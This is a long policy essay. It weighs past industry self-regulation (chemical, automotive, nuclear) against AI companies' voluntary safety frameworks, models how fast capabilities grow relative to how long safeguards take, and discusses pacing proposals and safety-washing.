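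King and Lenox had unusually good data, because federal law made manufacturers report their toxic emissions plant by plant. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how toxic it was. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. This stopped a large plastics factory from looking dirty just because it was large or made plastics. They then tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members', allowing for company size, public visibility and how polluting the company already was.

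Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies when the program began and improved more slowly afterwards. In a stricter test using companies that had joined late or left early, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have presented the raw trend as a success.

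A comparison like this can mislead if companies that join a code differ from those that do not. A company might join because its pollution is hard to reduce and it wants help, so slow progress would be the reason for joining, not a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into Responsible Care, but it would not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when such outside pressures bring their owner into the program,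 membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. King and Lenox had suggested that this could happen because a shared code makes companies look alike to outsiders, and a company under less scrutiny can put in less effort.

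The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion ruins the company's own plant, while much of the harm from its pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code works best on dangers a company already has reason to avoid. Among AI safeguards, protecting model weights from theft resembles accident prevention because the weights are valuable property, but holding back a profitable model does not.

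### What happened when Responsible Care tightened

Responsible Care became stricter in 1996, when the association added reviews by industry peers (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). A campaign group tested the program's openness before and after this change. In 1992 it telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which members were supposed to make public. Of the 58% that responded, only 17% answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the required information.

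From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. Outside criticism seems to have helped bring this about. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the program's defenders had answered the two researchers by pointing to new management rules and outside checks on security. Incrementalists hope for this process, in which published criticism of a weak first version leads to a stronger revision.

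The revision had no measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years and found no statistically significant difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant difference.

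The audit criteria probably explain part of this. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado noted that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a certified company could still run a dirty plant. They also reported that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. By the time the association brought in auditors, the law already required much of what the code asked for.

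Under the scoring rule applied earlier to AI frameworks, certification would count as a tightening because it added outside checking. Responsible Care is a warning that a revision can score well without reducing the danger.

### The carmakers' agreement

In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from 186 grams per kilometer in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the companies would aim for 165 to 170 grams by 2003 and then consider how to get closer to 120 grams by 2012. The Commission would monitor progress jointly with them, and it said it intended to propose a law if they failed or fell too far behind.

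This was a much better code than Responsible Care because it had a numerical target, a deadline, an interim check, official measurements and an explicit threat. The carmakers also beat the interim target, averaging about 163 grams in 2003. An incrementalist reviewing the agreement after five years would have had good reason to call it a success.

The carmakers then had to cut about 4.5 grams a year to reach 140. DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, shows that they cut less than 3 grams in total over the next three years. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits, and emissions fell by 2.7 grams that year and 4.7 the next, to an average of 152 grams in 2008. The carmakers had therefore delivered a little under three-quarters of the cut they had promised. The threat of law may well have caused the late improvement, but it was not the only pressure.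 *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributed the fuel-saving models of that period partly to record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars. The financial crisis may have contributed too.

The European Commission judged that voluntary commitments could not deliver further progress. Its *Proposal for a Regulation setting emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2007) suggested a charge for each gram over the limit on each car sold, rising to €95 by 2015. At that rate, a company selling a million cars a year that averaged 3 grams over the limit would have owed €285 million annually. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) made 130 grams the binding average, phased in from 2012 to 2015. ICCT (2018), a clean-transport research organization, calculated that this first binding target implied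 cuts of 1.7% a year, slower than the 2.1% implied by the voluntary target.

Carmakers nevertheless cut emissions more under the slower rule, responding far more to legal deadlines than to their own long-range promises. According to ICCT's *European Union CO2 Standards for New Passenger Cars and Vans* (2021), average emissions fell by 1.2% a year before regulation and by 3.5% a year under the first regulation. They then rose slightly until the next limit took effect in 2020, when they fell by about a fifth that year.

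Those figures come from laboratory tests, however. The European Court of Auditors reported in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) that new cars' emissions on the road did not fall between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers had concentrated on doing well in the laboratory. Road emissions began to fall only from 2020, as stricter limits pushed companies to sell electric cars. A binding law with heavy penalties therefore improved only test results in its first decade. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a rule depends on a test they can prepare for.

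### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It sends teams to inspect plants, including experienced staff from other companies. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research center, call these inspections "intrusive" and note that while the industry helps develop the standards, "INPO decides". INPO briefs chief executives directly. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since it began.

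INPO has no legal power. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the industry had created INPO to make its own operations safer, not to replace the NRC. But INPO is backed by the NRC's authority to license and inspect plants and fine their owners. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

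The companies also have a financial reason to want their competitors' plants inspected thoroughly. Under a federal law on nuclear liability, each operator helps pay for a serious accident at any other operator's plant. Devanney, a writer on nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realize they were one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

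In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the result a surprising success and credited INPO with a large part in transforming nuclear safety. His evidence is a detailed case study. Every operator joined INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. The NRC, the insurers and the shock of the accident also pushed operators to improve safety, so it is hard to say how much INPO would have achieved without them.

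### Online platforms, and a wider set of programs

The EU's disinformation code came under law faster than the carmakers' agreement did. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version in 2018, and it relied largely on their own reports of what they had done. A longer and more detailed version followed in 2022. Twitter left in 2023, which it was free to do because the code was voluntary. In 2025, seven years after the first version, the European Commission brought the code under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Signing is still optional, but the largest platforms that sign must now have independent auditors check whether they keep their commitments. The code's effect on disinformation is much harder to measure than a car's exhaust because people disagree about what to count.

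A broader survey by Li and colleagues (2014) also found mixed results. Of the thirteen evaluations of voluntary environmental and safety programs it reviewed, seven found that participants improved and six found no improvement or a deterioration, a success rate of 54%. That figure is less informative than it looks, because the evaluations cover only five programs. Seven of these evaluations examine the same program, a government scheme to reduce toxic chemicals, over roughly the same years, and four judged it effective while three did not. Given that disagreement, a confident verdict on something as new as AI frameworks would be premature.

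### How AI companies kept their promises

AI companies have their own short record with voluntary codes. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%.

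Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. The other five, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, must have averaged a little over half. Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to protect. Others may have had good security but kept quiet about it, since describing defenses in detail helps attackers. The scores therefore measure what companies visibly did. They also don't show what the commitments changed, because a company earned the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues' main criticism was that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the promises.

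The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 were more demanding. The twenty companies promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check.

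Publication is weak evidence of a framework's quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The team works at SaferAI and includes Siméon Campos, who had been urging AI companies to adopt conventional risk management since 2023, so the strict criteria are unsurprising. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in a young field. More damagingly, they found that many commitments are too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

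They graded texts rather than conduct, and did so before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That change is in tension with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable. It is hard to say whether it breaks the commitment, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

### Conditions that went with tightening

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identified the main ways an industry code can fail. Poor performers may join to hide their record, members may stop trying once they have joined, and companies that stay out may benefit when members' efforts improve the industry's reputation. The conditions in the table are ways of preventing these failures.

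| Condition | Responsible Care | Carmakers' agreement | INPO | AI frameworks, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None at first, auditors of management systems from 2005 | Official test results, monitored jointly | Teams from INPO and other companies visit plants | Partly, and mostly by invitation |
| Power to expel or punish | Expulsion possible but not used | None over single companies | Can report a plant to the regulator, and insurance depends on membership | None within the industry |
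| Shared liability | Reputation only | A collective target without penalties | Operators pay for one another's accidents | Reputation only |
| Credible threat of law | General fear of regulation | Explicit, but distant until 2007 | A regulator with licences and fines already in place | Partly, strongest in Europe |
| A measured result to aim for | No | Yes, in the laboratory | Performance-based evaluations | Thresholds for danger, but no agreed measure of remaining risk |
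| Outcome | Pollution no better or worse, fewer accidents in the early years | Just under three-quarters of the promised cut | Judged a success, without a comparison group | Not yet measurable |

INPO had nearly all of these conditions and has the best reputation. Because they arrived together, nobody can tell from this case which mattered most. King and Lenox point to penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Outsiders are less likely to go easy on a colleague, but they need enough information to notice poor performance. The later history of Responsible Care and the car regulation suggests that the outsiders also have to examine the danger itself. Responsible Care's auditors checked paperwork, and the officials regulating cars relied on a laboratory test that companies had learned to pass.

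AI frameworks are weakest on punishment and shared liability. No association can expel a developer, and competition law limits how far rival companies may punish one another. Developers do share a reputation to some extent. In 2026, security incidents at a few companies prompted lawmakers to propose rules for the whole industry. But King and Lenox saw a weakness in codes meant to protect a reputation. An industry can do that by changing how people see the danger, whereas nuclear operators who would have to pay for an accident need to prevent it.

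AI frameworks fall somewhere in the middle on inspection and legal backing. METR's reviews still depend on the companies' consent, whereas INPO's members cannot easily refuse an inspection. The EU's AI Office now has a role somewhat like the NRC's in backing INPO, but no American regulator does.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI case is harder than these precedents in some ways. Regulation shielded nuclear companies from much of the competition that other industries face, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. AI developers often give competition as their reason for not stopping. Carmakers also knew how to build more efficient cars and were arguing about the cost, while nobody yet knows what safeguards would be adequate for the most capable future models.

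When carmakers' progress stalled after 2003, their new cars were no worse than the previous year's, but an AI developer whose safeguards stall runs a growing risk because its models keep improving. A failure in AI may also be harder to recover from. European legislators could wait eleven years, watch the carmakers miss their target and then pass a law, because the harm from waiting was some extra carbon dioxide. Whether governments will have that long with AI depends on how quickly the technology advances.

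It will also be harder to learn from experience. The chemical studies used thousands of plants, annual emissions reports and a large group of companies outside the code. About a dozen AI companies have frameworks, their worst possible accidents have not happened, and the leading developers without frameworks are too few and too different to serve as a control group. Even if frameworks reduce the risk substantially, nobody will be able to show it the way economists showed the effects of Responsible Care.

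Other differences favor the incrementalists. A dozen companies can watch one another more easily than the 160 or so in Responsible Care could. Legislation also came much faster, since California required large developers to have frameworks two years after Anthropic published the first one, whereas eleven years passed between the European carmakers' promise and a regulation. But the California law lets each developer write and revise the commitments it has to keep, while the European regulation replaced the carmakers' promise with a numerical limit they could not change.

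## Why step-by-step governance depends on the pace of AI progress

The Time premise is that AI will advance slowly enough for companies to improve their frameworks, and for governments to turn them into law, before it becomes dangerous.

### Slow, continuous and observable growth

When people defend the premise by calling AI progress gradual, they can mean three different things. Progress is slow if ability takes a long time to double. It is continuous if each model is only a little better than the last. It is observable if tests reveal an ability before it becomes dangerous.

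Progress can be slow, free of jumps, or easy to notice without being the other two. Bacteria that double every twenty minutes grow fast but without jumps, and nobody sees them without a microscope. A geological fault may move only a few centimeters a year on average, but it can do so in sudden slips. Evidence that AI progress has no jumps is therefore not evidence that it is slow, or that anyone will notice the danger in time.

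### The warning margin

Under a framework, a company tests a model, decides whether it has reached a threshold, and builds the safeguards. The warning margin is the gap between the ability at which the company starts this process and the ability at which a model would be dangerous without the new safeguards. If the gap is counted in doublings of ability, the safeguards arrive in time when:

warning margin > (months to test + months to decide + months to build) ÷ months per doubling

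Suppose that testing a model takes three months, deciding how to respond takes one, and building safeguards takes six. If ability doubles every seven months, it grows 2.7-fold over those ten months, so the company has to start by the time its models reach 37% of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 5.7-fold, and the company has to start by 18%.

If the company starts two doublings early, it has fourteen months at the slower pace and finishes with four to spare. At the faster pace it has eight months, so the safeguards arrive two months late, when models are already at 1.4 times the dangerous level. This happens even though growth was smooth and the tests worked.

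Sudden jumps in ability and growth that the tests miss also require a wider margin. If a new model might land one doubling ahead of the trend, the margin has to be one doubling wider. At the seven-month pace, the company would then need a margin of 2.4 doublings, almost as much as smooth growth at the four-month pace would require. If the tests miss an ability for four months, the process takes four months longer.

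Decisions can also take much longer than a month. Karnofsky said that version 3 of Anthropic's policy took a year of hard work. The table applies the same arithmetic to that year and to the roughly eighteen months between New York's first vote on the RAISE Act and the date the amended law takes effect.

| Process | Months | Margin needed if ability doubles every 7 months | Margin needed if ability doubles every 4 months |
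|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 10 | 1.4 doublings (2.7 times) | 2.5 doublings (5.7 times) |
| Rewriting Anthropic's policy | 12 | 1.7 doublings (3.3 times) | 3 doublings (8 times) |
| New York's law | 18 | 2.6 doublings (5.9 times) | 4.5 doublings (23 times) |
| Illustrative case with a year to decide | 21 | 3 doublings (8 times) | 5.3 doublings (38 times) |

Companies can move much faster than Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, since it was not responding to an emergency. OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards 27 days after first suspecting that the model was at the Critical level, which is less than a quarter of the doubling time even at the four-month pace. The Time premise is therefore much more plausible for safeguards that a company can build alone than for laws.

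### How fast ability is doubling

The best-known measure of growth in AI capabilities is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the model may finish much sooner.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original trend for 2019 to 2025 as a doubling of AI time horizons about every seven months. Progress has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By October 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that pace, time horizons would grow about fivefold during the ten-month process, so the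 process needs a margin of that size, or between fourfold and eightfold across the interval.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is 1.2 doublings, so a company that started its process at a particular horizon could lose nearly half of a 2.5-doubling margin to measurement error.

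Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing scale has points that all represent the same improvement. The warning-margin condition assumes that danger rises with whatever is being measured. That is a reasonable approximation for cyberattacks, which are software tasks, but performance on a software test is weak evidence of how much a model helps someone grow a virus.

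Some people think these figures greatly exaggerate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve.

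This is reassuring about dangers that depend on messy, open-ended work, but less so about hacking, because an attacker can check at once whether an attack works. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also counts against Naam's view. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

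If AI is speeding up its own development, a past doubling time will understate the margin a company needs. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Three doublings, rather than two and a half, then fit into ten months, and the required margin rises from 5.7 times to 8. The acceleration may not continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the doubled speed ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but still found it plausible that a shortage would do so later.

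### Whether progress comes in jumps

Time horizons give weak evidence about jumps at the top of the scale. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, so the true figure might have been a little higher or several times higher. METR has since added longer tasks, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that METR does not measure every notable model.

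Forecasts have not filled this gap well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so the forecast allowed only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. The forecaster did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

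Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive environments, look much more like a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

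A sudden rise in a score can come from smooth growth in ability. If a test requires twenty correct steps in a row, and a model's error rate on each step keeps halving, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, its score goes from almost zero to 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. The first halving reduces errors by the same proportion as the others but barely changes the score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a test can give almost no warning until models are close to passing it, but it does not establish that ability jumped in 2026. The adapted setup also raised Astra's score by 30 points without any change in the model, so a company that relied on the standard setup would have underestimated the model.

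Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a more direct measure of AI's role in research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

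An increase from below 1% to 26% is at least 4.7 doublings in six months, far faster than the growth in time horizons. But the share of work done by AI depends on when people choose to delegate tasks. If researchers delegate a type of task once a model succeeds at it 90% of the time, an improvement from 88% to 91% could move a great deal of work to the model at once. Two measurements six months apart also cannot show whether the share rose steadily or jumped in a single month. This may matter less for governance than it seems, because AI's effect on the speed of research can change quickly even if the models improve smoothly.

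The debate over Claude Mythos comes closest to testing for a jump directly. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress leapt once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that account untenable. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. The evidence for faster growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for a jump, though there may have been both.

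Outsiders are also more likely than developers to see jumps in capability. In December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic can watch its models improve step by step, but anyone who has to wait for a release may see several steps at once. A pause in releases, like the one Anthropic began on November 30, can widen this gap, although Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model.

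### Starting earlier

One response to the problem of speed is to add a safety buffer by starting the process well before models become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete 40-hour tasks. A company with a ten-month process would have to start when its models reached about 15 hours if task length doubled every seven months, or about 7 hours if it doubled every four. Tests may also still work at those levels, as METR's did below 16 hours.

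However, Opus 4.6 had passed 7 hours and, within the margin of error, 15 hours by February 2026. A company using this buffer would have had to prepare for danger from that model and every stronger one since, perhaps unnecessarily. The expense of preparing gives the company a reason to choose a narrower buffer, which is easy to justify because nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Even the European code lets the developer decide the size of the buffer.

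A second reply is that a company can act as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on this basis, and OpenAI used the same reasoning when it announced in August that Astra might be at the Critical level. In the illustrative case, this removes the three months of testing from the calculation, so the required margin at the four-month pace falls from 2.5 doublings to 1.75, a factor of 3.4. If the company has also built the safeguards in advance, it needs almost no margin.

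This is a strong reply for safeguards that developers know how to build, but a much weaker one for safeguards that still require research, because a precautionary decision does not shorten the research. Such a decision also does little to speed up lawmaking, because ambiguous evidence rarely persuades governments to act, as Anthropic found.

### Slowing development to fit the process

Developers could also satisfy the condition by making each doubling take longer. OpenAI did this briefly in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would make slowing down more systematic.

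The first came on July 28, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could matter a great deal, because a company or country is unlikely to slow down for long if it cannot check that its rivals have done the same.

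But the letter asked only for the ability to slow down. Axios observed in August that the leading companies had all settled on the word "pacing", which it considered milder, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. An international effort would probably also be the slowest process of all. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If negotiators took two years, AI ability would double six times at the four-month pace before anyone could use the tools.

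Amodei's own proposal, from November, is more specific. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. This last provision resembles a capability-threshold framework with a legal duty to stop, which neither California nor New York has enacted.

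The most novel part is a "speed limit" that would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei suggested the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

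Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and each one doubles ability. If all work on the next model stopped during a 90-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to about seven months, and the margin needed for the ten-month process would fall from 2.5 doublings to 1.4. With a 14-day wait, it would fall only to about 2.2. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and would lose only the extra help the new one could have given them.

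The speed limit also depends on someone deciding that a model is "significantly" more capable, so it has the same measurement problem as a framework. A developer could try to avoid the limit by improving its models in many small steps. The limit could also let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a wait that actually delayed each model by three months would use up the lead in two to four models if Chinese developers kept their pace. He proposes tighter export controls to prevent this, but they may not work.

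The political obstacles may be larger. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge partly fits, since large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones, but the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, where they would restrain Anthropic itself. A law would still take time to pass, and each year of delay would allow three more doublings at the four-month pace.

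OpenAI's proposal would tie the pace of development to progress on safety. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

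In principle, stopping growth at a limit until the safeguards are ready is the best answer to the warning-margin problem. A fixed wait ends whether or not they are ready. If the limit were below the dangerous level, even a slow process could finish in time. Loss is also a practical measure because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before the later stages of training.

Those later stages are also the proposal's main weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He argued that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. That last effect would be unfortunate because reinforcement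 learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding, and coding ability is what makes a model good at hacking.

Computing power would not easily replace loss as a measure. 机器之心 also reported that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. California uses that level to define frontier models, but a limit set there would not have held those models back. Kaplan offered to work with other companies on better measures.

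Even with a perfect measure, companies would have to agree on what counts as understanding a model well enough to continue, which neither side managed to define in the 2023 debate over pauses. Each company would also adopt Pachocki's limits voluntarily and on its own. The first company to reach a limit would have to stop while its competitors caught up, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it was unwilling to do that.

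## False reassurance and the charge of safety-washing

A framework that falls behind the models it covers can do harm if people keep trusting it. Critics make two separate complaints about this. One is false reassurance, in which a framework leads people to believe that risk is better controlled than it is. The other is safety-washing, in which a company gains a reputation for safety from words or gestures that suggest more safety than it delivers.

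False reassurance and safety-washing can each happen without the other. Suppose a company tests its models conscientiously, describes the tests accurately and lists what they might miss. A minister who reads only the headline may still conclude that the danger is under control, although the company misled nobody. Another company might try to safety-wash by publishing a framework it doesn't intend to follow, but reassure no one because no reader believes it.

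Safety-washing can succeed even while everyone remains worried about AI, because a developer's reputation depends partly on how it compares with its rivals. If customers correctly think AI may end in catastrophe but wrongly believe that one developer is much more careful than the others, that developer can win their business with promises it does not keep.

### Whether safety-washing requires intent

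The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing". *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates greenwashing with hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. The post defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might, for instance, set up a safety team and feature it in publicity but give it little power.

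By November 2023 the term "safety-washing" had entered arguments about government policy. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied it to Britain's recent summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that the largest models are unsafe by design because nobody fully understands software that complex, so certifying them would not make them safe. He compared OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result. Unlike the peanut company, which deceived people on purpose, the governments at Bletchley Park could have given AI companies unearned legitimacy without meaning to deceive anyone.

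Researchers who study greenwashing disagree about whether it has to be intentional, but most definitions don't mention intent. Delmas and Burbano (2011) define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. Bowen (2014), in *After greenwashing*, observed that academic use of the term had narrowed toward deliberate cases. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, argued for a broad definition that covers any communication that gives people an overly positive view of an organization's environmental record. They reasoned that people can infer too much even from careful wording. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 articles and found that 11.1% explicitly mentioned intent, while 38.9% mentioned a gap between what an organization claims and what it does. The 11.1% figure probably slightly understates how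 many definitions treat greenwashing as intentional, since words like "deceptive" can imply intent.

There are good reasons to leave intent out of the definition of safety-washing too. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, and a large company has many. The researchers who write a framework may believe what it says while the sales department uses it to close deals. The company gains the same undeserved reputation whether or not it meant to mislead anyone, and the public has the same reason to object.

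But a definition based only on results has a problem in AI that it does not have with carbon emissions. One commenter on *Beware safety washing* said that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and worried that the term would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who favored a different one. Lyon and Montgomery have a similar reservation about Delmas and Burbano's definition, which assumes that someone can sum up a company's whole environmental performance as good or bad.

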